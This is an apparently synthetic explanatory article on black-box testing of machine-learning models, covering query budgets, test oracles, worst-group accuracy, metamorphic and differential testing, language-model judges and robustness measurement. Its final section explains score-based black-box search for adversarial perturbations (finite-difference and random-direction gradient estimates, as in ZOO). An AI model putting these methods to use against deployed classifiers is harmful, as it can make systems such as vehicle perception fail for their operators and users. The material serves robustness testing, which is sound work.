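# Black-box testing of machine-learning components

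## What makes a learned model hard to test from the outside?

In black-box testing, the tester chooses a system's inputs and draws conclusions from its outputs, without seeing the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour). Software engineers have worked this way for decades, usually with a written list of requirements. Learned models have made black-box testing both harder and more common. It is often the only option for a hospital buying an X-ray classifier or an outside laboratory examining a company's language model.

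The system under test is the learned component, or the whole product that contains it. A query is one input together with the system's output for it, and the query budget is the number of queries the tester can make. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, that rate limits and the price of each query often keep that number low. Limited testing time often does too. In 2025 two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

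### What comes back from a query

Models differ in how much information they return. A face-recognition service may return only a label, "match" or "no match". Many commercial classifiers add confidence scores for their few most likely labels, and some return a score for every label they can assign. Scores help because they can change while the label stays the same, so the tester can see that a change to the input has brought the system closer to an error. With only a label, the tester sees no difference until the error happens.

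Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some interfaces also give the probability the model assigned to each token. Without those probabilities, the tester has to estimate them by sending the same query many times and counting how often each output appears.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box testing, the opposite of black-box testing, as testing with full access to the system. The tester can see the system's weights, the intermediate values it computes, and the gradients that show how those computations respond to small changes, and can also train it further. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box auditor to someone who is allowed to crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who is also allowed to inspect every part.

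Grey-box testing lies between black-box and white-box testing, but writers disagree about where. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box information. The American standards agency NIST (2025) treats confidence scores as part of ordinary query access, and its typical grey-box attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the word for a company that runs somebody else's model and holds the logs and prompts. The simplest rule is to go by the interface. If it returns token probabilities when queried, they are outputs, and a test that reads them is still a black-box test.

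*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations of advanced AI models are black-box tests. Insiders also use black-box methods, more often than one might expect. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box if its workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. A network with billions of weights can be too complex even for the people who built it.

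### Why ordinary test methods fall short

Suppose an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free. A tester reads the rule, divides orders into those below 50 euros and those of 50 or more, and tries one or two from each class plus the boundary values, 49.99 and 50.00. Half a dozen queries may be enough, because the rule gives the right answer for every order and a program that handles an order of 20 euros correctly will almost certainly handle one of 21 correctly too.

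A learned model has no written rule that defines the correct output for each input. Its only specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, and this is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Nor can anyone write the missing rule afterwards. For example, nobody can state in terms of pixels what makes a picture contain a car. A tester may therefore have an output but no test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether the output is acceptable. Agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools) are even harder to test, because several different answers to one request may all be acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that acceptability can depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead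 made the request.

A learned model's correct answer on one input is weak evidence about nearby inputs, so a tester cannot safely let one case stand for a whole group of similar inputs. For training examples to guide a model on new inputs, the model has to behave smoothly, giving an input that lies between two examples an answer that lies between theirs. Models often do this, but NIST describes images in which a change too small for a person to notice changes the classifier's answer to one the attacker chose. Attackers can find such changes using only the labels or scores the model returns.

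Repeating a test may also give a different result. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the values of language models, recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They differed because the way the server grouped requests into batches slightly altered the arithmetic. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 outputs matched. A single pass therefore proves little, since a query that produces a harmful answer one time in a hundred will usually look harmless when run once.

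A model is more likely to go wrong where its training data has gaps, and a tester who has not seen the data does not know where to look for these errors. Seeing the data would only partly help, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture and the training settings. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats access to the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

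Software engineers can measure what share of a program's statements and branches their tests have run, which gives them a rough idea of when to stop testing. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, so teams rely on their own judgement of how many edge cases are enough.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The usual test of a classifier avoids most of these difficulties by relying on many labelled examples. Developers keep some of these examples out of training and report the share that the model classifies correctly. This share, called held-out accuracy, is a good measure for many purposes, but it is an average, so it can hide poor performance on particular kinds of input.

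Take a model that is 60% accurate on 2% of its inputs and 99.8% accurate on all the others. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.02 \times 0.600 + 0.98 \times 0.998 = 0.990,$$

or 99.0%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 200 belong to the small group and the model gets 80 of them wrong. It gets about 20 wrong among the remaining 9,800. Four-fifths of the errors fall on a fiftieth of the inputs, and a person in the small group gets a wrong answer two times in five, where everyone else gets one about once in 500. Nothing in the figure of 99.0% gives this away.

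A model's average performance depends on the mix of inputs used to measure it. The mix that matters is the operational distribution, meaning the inputs the system will receive in real use and how often each occurs. If the small group in the example grew from 2% to 20% of the inputs, overall accuracy would drop to 91.8%, even though the model had not changed. This problem arises regularly in medical imaging. The National Academies give the example of a system trained at a university hospital and then installed in one that treats military veterans or people from rural areas.

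Worst-case performance is performance on the most damaging input, condition or group within a stated range. The range has to be stated, because over all single inputs the worst case of almost any model is simply a wrong answer. Over groups the notion is more informative. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the worst-group risk of a model as the largest average loss in any of its groups. In symbols,

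$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_m), \qquad \text{where } R_g = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups, and $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs and correct answers within group $g$. The loss $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's answer on one example, and $\mathbb{E}_{P_g}$ averages it over the group to give $R_g$. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest error rate of any group, which is 0.40 in the worked case. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so it is highest when all inputs come from the worst group. It therefore cannot exceed $R_{\text{worst}}$, however the groups' shares change, as long as the model's behaviour within each group stays the same.

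Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset to produce a gap between a classifier's average accuracy and its accuracy on its worst group. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land, so that most birds stood in front of the expected background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier trained on these images reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

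Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 held-out images. Its accuracy was 0.87 overall, 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the images into 15 groups. In one group accuracy fell to 0.61, because the model called nearly every image positive. Part of that gap comes from the method, since the clustering used the model's own predictions. In another group accuracy was 0.89, but sensitivity, the share of truly enlarged hearts that the model found, was 0.10. That estimate is rough, with a margin of error as wide as the figure itself. Still, where few patients have a condition, a model can miss most of them and remain accurate.

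Held-out accuracy gives every error the same weight. A driving system that fails to recognise a pedestrian is penalised no more than one that fails to recognise a can on the street. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that the 1% of cases a model gets wrong can include severe failures, which its 99% accuracy conceals.

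### Four kinds of failure

Four kinds of failure are typical of learned models, and a good average is compatible with all of them.

One difficulty is that learned models can be sensitive to small changes in the input. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world using only stickers. Another difficulty is that severe failures can be rare. An aircraft collision-avoidance system may handle an enormous number of encounters correctly and then, in one unusual geometry, let two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

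Unwanted bias is a difference in how the system treats groups of people. The chest X-ray model of Bissoto and colleagues found 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 43% among white patients, but it also wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients without the condition, compared with 6% of such white patients. Which group is worse off depends on whether a missed diagnosis or a false alarm does more harm, and a tester cannot determine that from accuracy alone (0.83 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients).

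Last, a learned model can behave in ways that nobody specified. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on snow in the background to identify bears. Such a system can label every photograph in a test set correctly, as long as the bears in it stand in snow.

### Finding a failure, the likeliest failure, and the failure probability

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks for a tester with a limited query budget. They define these tasks for vehicles, aircraft and robots in a simulator, but the definitions also apply to other systems.

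Let $x$ be a disturbance trajectory, which consists of everything the tester can vary in the simulated surroundings at each step, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The function $f$ runs the simulation with the system under test inside it, and $f(x)$ is the resulting sequence of states. The safety property $\psi$ can be treated as the set of all acceptable sequences, for example all flights in which two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If $f(x) \notin \psi$, the run violated the property. The distribution $p(x)$ describes how likely each disturbance trajectory is in real use, so it serves as the operational distribution.

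Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure that real use is most likely to produce:

$$\arg\max_{x} \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi,$$

where $\arg\max$ means "the $x$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible".

Failure probability estimation puts a number on all failures together:

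$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}$ averages it over disturbances drawn from $p$. The result is the chance that a run drawn from real use violates the property.

A toy example shows how the answers differ. A braking system can meet only four situations: a clear road (probability 0.900), fog (0.080), a child stepping out in clear weather (0.019), and a child stepping out in fog (0.001). It fails in both situations with a child. Finding either failure is enough for falsification, even the very rare one. The most likely failure is the child in clear weather, and the failure probability is 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.020.

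For a classifier, $x$ is a single input and $\psi$ says which outputs are acceptable. If any wrong label counts as a violation, the model in the worked case above has a failure probability of 0.01, and one misclassified input is enough to falsify it. Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment fixed, so the same $x$ always leads to the same result. Language models therefore need a small change to the formulas. If the output is random, the 0 or 1 for each input becomes the probability that a sampled response to that query produces the violation. This is the query's elicitation probability, and its average over $p$ is the failure probability.

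Falsification needs no knowledge of $p$, and one counterexample refutes the claim that the system never violates $\psi$. A search that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence, because proving that no failure exists by sampling alone could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. The other two tasks depend on $p$, which engineers build from expert judgement or recorded data. If the braking system is deployed in a district where children step out ten times as often, its failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20, and the old estimate is wrong even if every simulated run was perfect.

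## How can a tester recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one?

The computer scientist William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978 for the means of judging an output, such as a table of correct answers, a formula or an expert. Most testing methods assumed that an oracle existed. Elaine Weyuker objected in the early 1980s that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, which is called the test oracle problem. Software that finds the shortest route through a large road network is a typical case, because nobody can confirm that a route is the shortest without solving the same problem again.

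A crash is nearly always wrong, so a tester needs no oracle to recognise it, but learned models seldom fail so visibly. A classifier that overlooks a pedestrian still returns a well-formed answer. People can label a sample of inputs by hand, and held-out accuracy is measured against such labels. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that hand labelling rarely scales for language models. These models are so sensitive to phrasing that a tester may need millions of inputs, and the people labelling them may disagree about what counts as correct. Testers therefore look for substitutes that need few or no labels.

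### Testing a relation instead of an answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes building new tests from those that found no error, which testers usually set aside. Suppose route software reports a shortest distance of 34 from x to y. The tester can look for an error without knowing the true distance. If the network has no one-way streets, the software must report 34 from y to x as well. The tester can also pick a junction on the reported route and ask for the shortest distances from x to the junction and from the junction to y, which must add up to 34.

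The original query in such a test is the source input, and the changed one is the follow-up input. A metamorphic relation is a rule saying how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

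Here $f$ is the system under test, $x_1$ the source input and $x_2$ the follow-up input. $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the relation between the inputs, and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. If $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds but $\mathcal{R}_o$ does not, the system has violated the metamorphic relation.

A tester can check a program that computes sines with the identity $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$, which holds for every $x$. If the source input is 1.234, the follow-up input is $\pi - 1.234$, or about 1.908. If the programmer approximated the sine by $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$, which is accurate only for small $x$, the program returns 0.9447 for the source input and 0.9612 for the follow-up. The two outputs should match up to rounding, so the tester knows that the program is faulty without looking up the sine of 1.234. The tester cannot tell from the mismatch alone which output is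 wrong. Here both are, since the true value is 0.9438.

For an image classifier, the source input could be a photograph of a road sign and the follow-up the same photograph made 10% brighter. Both should get the same label. If the classifier returns "stop" for one and "yield" for the other, the tester knows that at least one label is wrong without knowing what the sign is. The same relation can be applied to any number of photographs. A relation must suit the task, however, because mirroring a photograph doesn't change whether it shows a cat but does reverse the meaning of a "left turn only" sign. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Columbia University applied relations of this kind to three neural networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. They changed the lighting and weather in the images, checked whether the steering angle stayed similar, and found many inputs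 for which it did not.

*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) gives a text example in which the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The source input is "Nothing - All good for purpose", and the follow-up, with a few typing errors, is "Nohting! - All god for purpoes". A language model classified one version as positive and the other as negative, which violates the relation that typing errors should not change the classification.

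### Invariance and direction

All the relations for images and text so far are invariance relations, which require the output to stay the same. A directional relation restricts which way the output may change. For example, adding an insult to a review must not improve its score.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built both kinds of test into CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. In late 2019 they tried it on the sentiment-analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, using unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. In one test of direction, they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." to the end of each tweet and counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1, a threshold that kept trivial changes from counting as errors. Google's service failed on 34.6% of the tweets, Amazon's on 5.0% and Microsoft's on 0.8%. In a test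 of invariance, they replaced one place name with another, and Google's service changed its prediction for 20.8% of the tweets. Swapping names that signal sex or ethnicity turns the same procedure into a test for bias. Microsoft's own team, whose service had already gone through many rounds of testing, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about.

Directional relations matter because invariance is easy to satisfy. A classifier that labels every review positive passes every invariance test, just as a sine program that always returns 0.5 satisfies the sine relation.

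Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, ran both kinds of test on a small pretrained classifier with about 200 sentences. The classifier's label stayed the same for 100% of the sentences after synonym replacement, 98.5% after typing errors and 96.5% after changes in word order. When they inserted a negation, turning "The movie was good" into "The movie was not good", the label correctly flipped in only 28.5% of cases. They made the negations with a template, so some of these sentences may have been awkward or ambiguous. Still, a tester who ran only the invariance tests would have thought the classifier was nearly perfect.

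### Random laser points and missing obstacles

In early 2018 the software-testing researchers Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They concentrated on the part that detects obstacles with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Each frame from the scanner is a 3D cloud of more than 100,000 points. The software discards the points outside the drivable area and searches the rest for cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other objects.

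No practical oracle exists for a cloud of that size, but Baidu's description of the software implies a relation. Points outside the drivable area should have no influence, so a few extra points out there, which might be dust or sensor noise, must not make an obstacle on the road disappear. If $O$ is the set of obstacles detected in the original frame and $O'$ the set detected after the points were added, then

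$$O \subseteq O'.$$

Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 frames at random from recordings that Baidu had published, added 10 random points outside the drivable area of each, and ran the detector on both versions. They did the same with 100 and with 1,000 points. To keep the check simple, they compared only the number of obstacles detected and counted a violation when the detector found fewer after the points were added.

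| Points added | Frames in which the detector reported fewer obstacles | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% |

Even 1,000 points are less than 1% of a frame. In one case 10 points were enough to make a pedestrian vanish. The true violation rates can only be higher, because the count stays the same if a real obstacle disappears and a false one appears. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error.

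The violations show that the detector did not meet its own specification, but these percentages are not failure probabilities for a car on the road. The points were random rather than modelled on real dust, and the recordings came from a single morning. The experiment also left out the tracker, a later stage that follows obstacles from frame to frame and might keep track of one that the detector briefly misses. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) covers five detection models, including one from Apollo, and reports that removing as few as two points can noticeably reduce detection.

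### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on three models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging sentiment, naming the relation between two people or things, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On average, the models violated a metamorphic relation in 18% of tests. The rate ranged from almost zero for some metamorphic relations to 80% for one that swaps two entities and expects the opposite relation between them. GPT-4 had the lowest average, 14%.

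Because language models answer partly by chance, a violation may not recur. Cho and colleagues therefore reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. In 62% of these tests, the model violated the relation in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% it did so in all ten.

They had chosen datasets with known answers, so they could see what the relations missed. The table gives the rounded share of all tests in each combination.

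| | Answer to the source input was right | Answer to the source input was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The model's answer to the source input was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those. Strict marking explains part of this, because two people can be related in several ways and the marking accepted only one. But natural language inference has only three possible answers, which a program can compare exactly, and the relation still held in about four-fifths of its tests with a wrong source answer. A model that gets a sentence wrong will often get the paraphrase wrong in the same way. The 11% in the table are the opposite case, where a check against the known answer would have found no error but the relation pointed to a possible one in the follow-up.

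### When the change alters the right answer

The main objection to metamorphic testing is that some changes to the input alter the correct answer, so the system is right to respond differently. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms. If that share held for all violations, the average violation rate of 18% would correspond to a real error rate of about 11%. This estimate is rough because the sample gave rare and common violations equal weight. In the earlier studies of language software that Cho and colleagues reviewed, false alarms made up between 0% and 57% of violations, with the highest figures in machine translation.

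The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and failing to recognise it is hardly a fault in a model. Other changes work for one task but not another. "Tallest" and "highest" are interchangeable in a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a film review's score.

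Comparing outputs also caused false alarms. For free-form answers, the researchers used a second program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. It often treated "unknown" and a longer refusal to answer as different, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. It could also treat "son" and "successor" as different answers about Charles I and Charles II, though both are correct.

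A tester can loosen the relation, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a relation that is too weak misses failures, while one that is too strong produces false alarms. The survey recommends that subject experts review the relations before use, especially when a language model has proposed them.

Another remedy is to filter the changed inputs automatically. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a language-inference model to check whether each variant keeps the meaning of the original, and the tester uses only those that pass. Human reviewers judged 94.7% of the accepted variants valid. The filter also rejects some good variants, but this is reasonable because generating another variant takes far less time than having a person investigate a false alarm.

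Hyun and colleagues keep all the variants but give less weight to the doubtful ones. They multiply the violation rate by the similarity in meaning between the original and the changed text. A set of changes with a violation rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. A much harsher set, which leaves texts like "Nohin! - All od fr purpe", has a violation rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11, and scores 0.07. A tester can use this score to choose among relations, but not to determine whether a particular violation is real.

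In a few fields, there is little doubt about how a change to the input should affect the output. Replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so a model that looks for security holes should return the same verdict on both versions. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that use such behaviour-preserving changes. Rules about how outputs should respond to changed inputs are called metamorphic relations. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that people usually guess, mine or crowd-source these relations, but that in optimisation a tester can prove them mathematically.

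Where false alarms remain, Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations designed for the specific system, rerunning them whenever the model or its instructions change, and tracking the violation rate. A stable share of false alarms matters less here because the tester is looking for a sudden increase in that rate.

### Comparing several models

Weyuker also described the pseudo-oracle, a separately written program that takes the same inputs as the system under test so that a tester can compare their outputs. Engineers now call this differential testing, which *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) defines as comparing the outputs of different implementations, versions or configurations. A tester can apply it to learned models by sending the same query to several models and investigating any disagreements.

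If a question has exactly one right answer, two models that disagree on it cannot both be right. The sum of their error rates is therefore at least the share of questions on which they disagree, which a tester can measure without an answer key. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. If two models disagree on 38% of the questions, at least one of them must be wrong on 19% or more.

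Disagreement also helps to find individual errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which one model's wrong translation had passed the checks. The team found the error only because they tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed. A tester still has to investigate each disagreement, and even an established reference can be wrong. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026), a language model disagreed with a standard checking tool on 86 of 1,130 programs. In 28 of those cases the model was right and the tool had missed an error.

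Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, because models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong, including one on which every model picked the same wrong answer.

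Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much slips through. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and $\rho$ the correlation between these errors. The probability that both accept it is

$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors (1 for an error, 0 for none).

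If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of false claims. Comparing their outputs then exposes 90% of the better model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the models' text outputs, both models accept 2.1% of false claims, and the comparison exposes only 57% of the better model's errors. In their experiments with 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

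Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. Using classifiers that read the models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

They also propose a check that needs no labels and is in effect a metamorphic relation. The tester asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

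### Language models as judges

A judge model is a language model that reads another system's output, usually with written instructions on what counts as acceptable, and returns a verdict or a score. It can assess open-ended answers for which no one has a metamorphic relation. However, its verdicts also come from a learned model, so testers have to check them against human judgments.

The usual method is to have people mark a sample of outputs, have the judge mark the same sample, and compare. The plain share of matching verdicts can mislead. If people accept 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

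$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side accepts. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine judge models from seven families with an unusually solid human reference, the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. On 1,000 natural language inference items, the judges differed from the human majority on 28% to 36%. People disagreed about many of these items, which makes the error rates look worse than they would on clear cases. A majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

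The vote added so little because the judges made the same mistakes. Kohli converts the average correlation between their errors, $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. Even when all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong for about one item in eleven. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

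A sample marked by people also allows the tester to correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of all the answers it reads. If $\pi$ is the true share of bad answers, then

$$0.80\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi) = 0.08,$$

which gives $\pi = 0.04$. The system fails half as often as the judge's count suggests, and 60% of the flagged answers are fine.

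The rates of 80% and 5% have to be measured on the system under test, because a judge marks some models more accurately than others. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, since a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer. The researchers advise checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers.

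## How is sensitivity to small input changes measured?

A test of an invariance relation shows whether one particular change to an input alters the output. Measuring sensitivity requires a claim about all small changes at once. A classifier $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if no change within a distance $\varepsilon$ alters its output:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

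Here $x'$ is the perturbed input, $\|x' - x\|$ is its distance from the original, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit the tester sets. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan) applies this definition to images that the classifier labels correctly, so any $x'$ with a different label is a fault, and the perturbation that leads to it is harmful.

### Choosing a distance

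An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Testers commonly measure the distance between two images in one of two ways. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

The two distances permit very different changes. For images whose values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value by all 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it changes each by less than one level. Brightening the whole image by 8 levels, which a person would hardly notice, gives an L2 distance of about 12.

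No formula fully captures what people regard as the same picture, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call the best measure of similarity an open question. A slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the scene the same. Testers usually limit the size of such changes by degrees of rotation, strength of blur or similar measures. For text, they count edits, or they reword the input and check that the meaning is the same.

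If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the allowed region around one image may contain images that belong to another class. Any classifier that uses more than one label must change its output somewhere, so none can be robust everywhere. To avoid some false alarms, Downing and Bultan do not count a changed label as a fault where the regions around two images with different labels in the data overlap. They also keep every input value within its valid range.

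### Three measurements that can disagree

Suppose a tester takes ten photographs that a classifier labels correctly and applies 100 random perturbations to each, all within $\varepsilon$. The label never changes for six of the photographs, but 5 of the 100 perturbations change it for each of the other four. The classifier is right on 980 of the 1,000 perturbed images, so its average accuracy under perturbation is 98%, but 40% of the photographs have at least one harmful perturbation. The average is useful to someone whose camera adds random noise. An attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, so the 40% is more relevant where attacks are expected.

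A tester can also measure how small a harmful perturbation can be:

$$r^*(x) = \min \{ \|x' - x\| : f(x') \neq f(x) \}.$$

The size of an input's smallest harmful perturbation, $r^*$, does not depend on $\varepsilon$. A tester who knew $r^*$ for every input could compute the share of inputs with a harmful perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of average accuracy, but it only bounds the other two quantities. More testing might reveal harmful perturbations for any of the remaining six photographs, so the true share is at least 40%. The smallest harmful perturbation found so far is an upper bound on $r^*$. To tighten these bounds, a tester has to search for harmful perturbations rather than sample at random.

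### Searching with scores

With a score for every label, a tester can calculate how close an image is to being misclassified. Let $F_c(x)$ be the score for label $c$ and $y$ the original label. The margin is

$$m(x) = \log F_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} \log F_c(x),$$

and the label changes when the margin falls below zero. Chen and colleagues use logarithms because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly the whole score to one label, which makes changes in the other scores hard to use.

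A white-box tester can compute the gradient of the margin, which says how it responds to each value in the image. A black-box tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising one value by a tiny amount $h$, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the margins:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. If $h$ is 0.0001 and the two margins are 2.00003 and 1.99998, the slope is 0.25. Lowering value $i$ by 0.1 should therefore reduce the margin by about 0.025.

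Estimating the slope for each value takes two queries, so one complete estimate for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. Chen and colleagues calculated that it takes 536,406 for Inception-v3, a classifier that uses larger images, and a search may need hundreds of steps. To use fewer queries, they estimated the slope for only 128 values at a time, which takes 256 queries. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the image, which reduced a complete estimate to 6,144 queries. Their attack was about as effective as a leading white-box attack of the time.

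Another way to save queries is to change all the values at once in a random direction. With $n$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{m(x + h u_j) - m(x - h u_j)}{2h}\, u_j,$$

where each $u_j$ is a list of 150,528 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The fraction measures how steeply the margin rises or falls along $u_j$, and the formula weights each direction by that slope. For small $h$ the result is correct on average, and 50 directions take only 100 queries.

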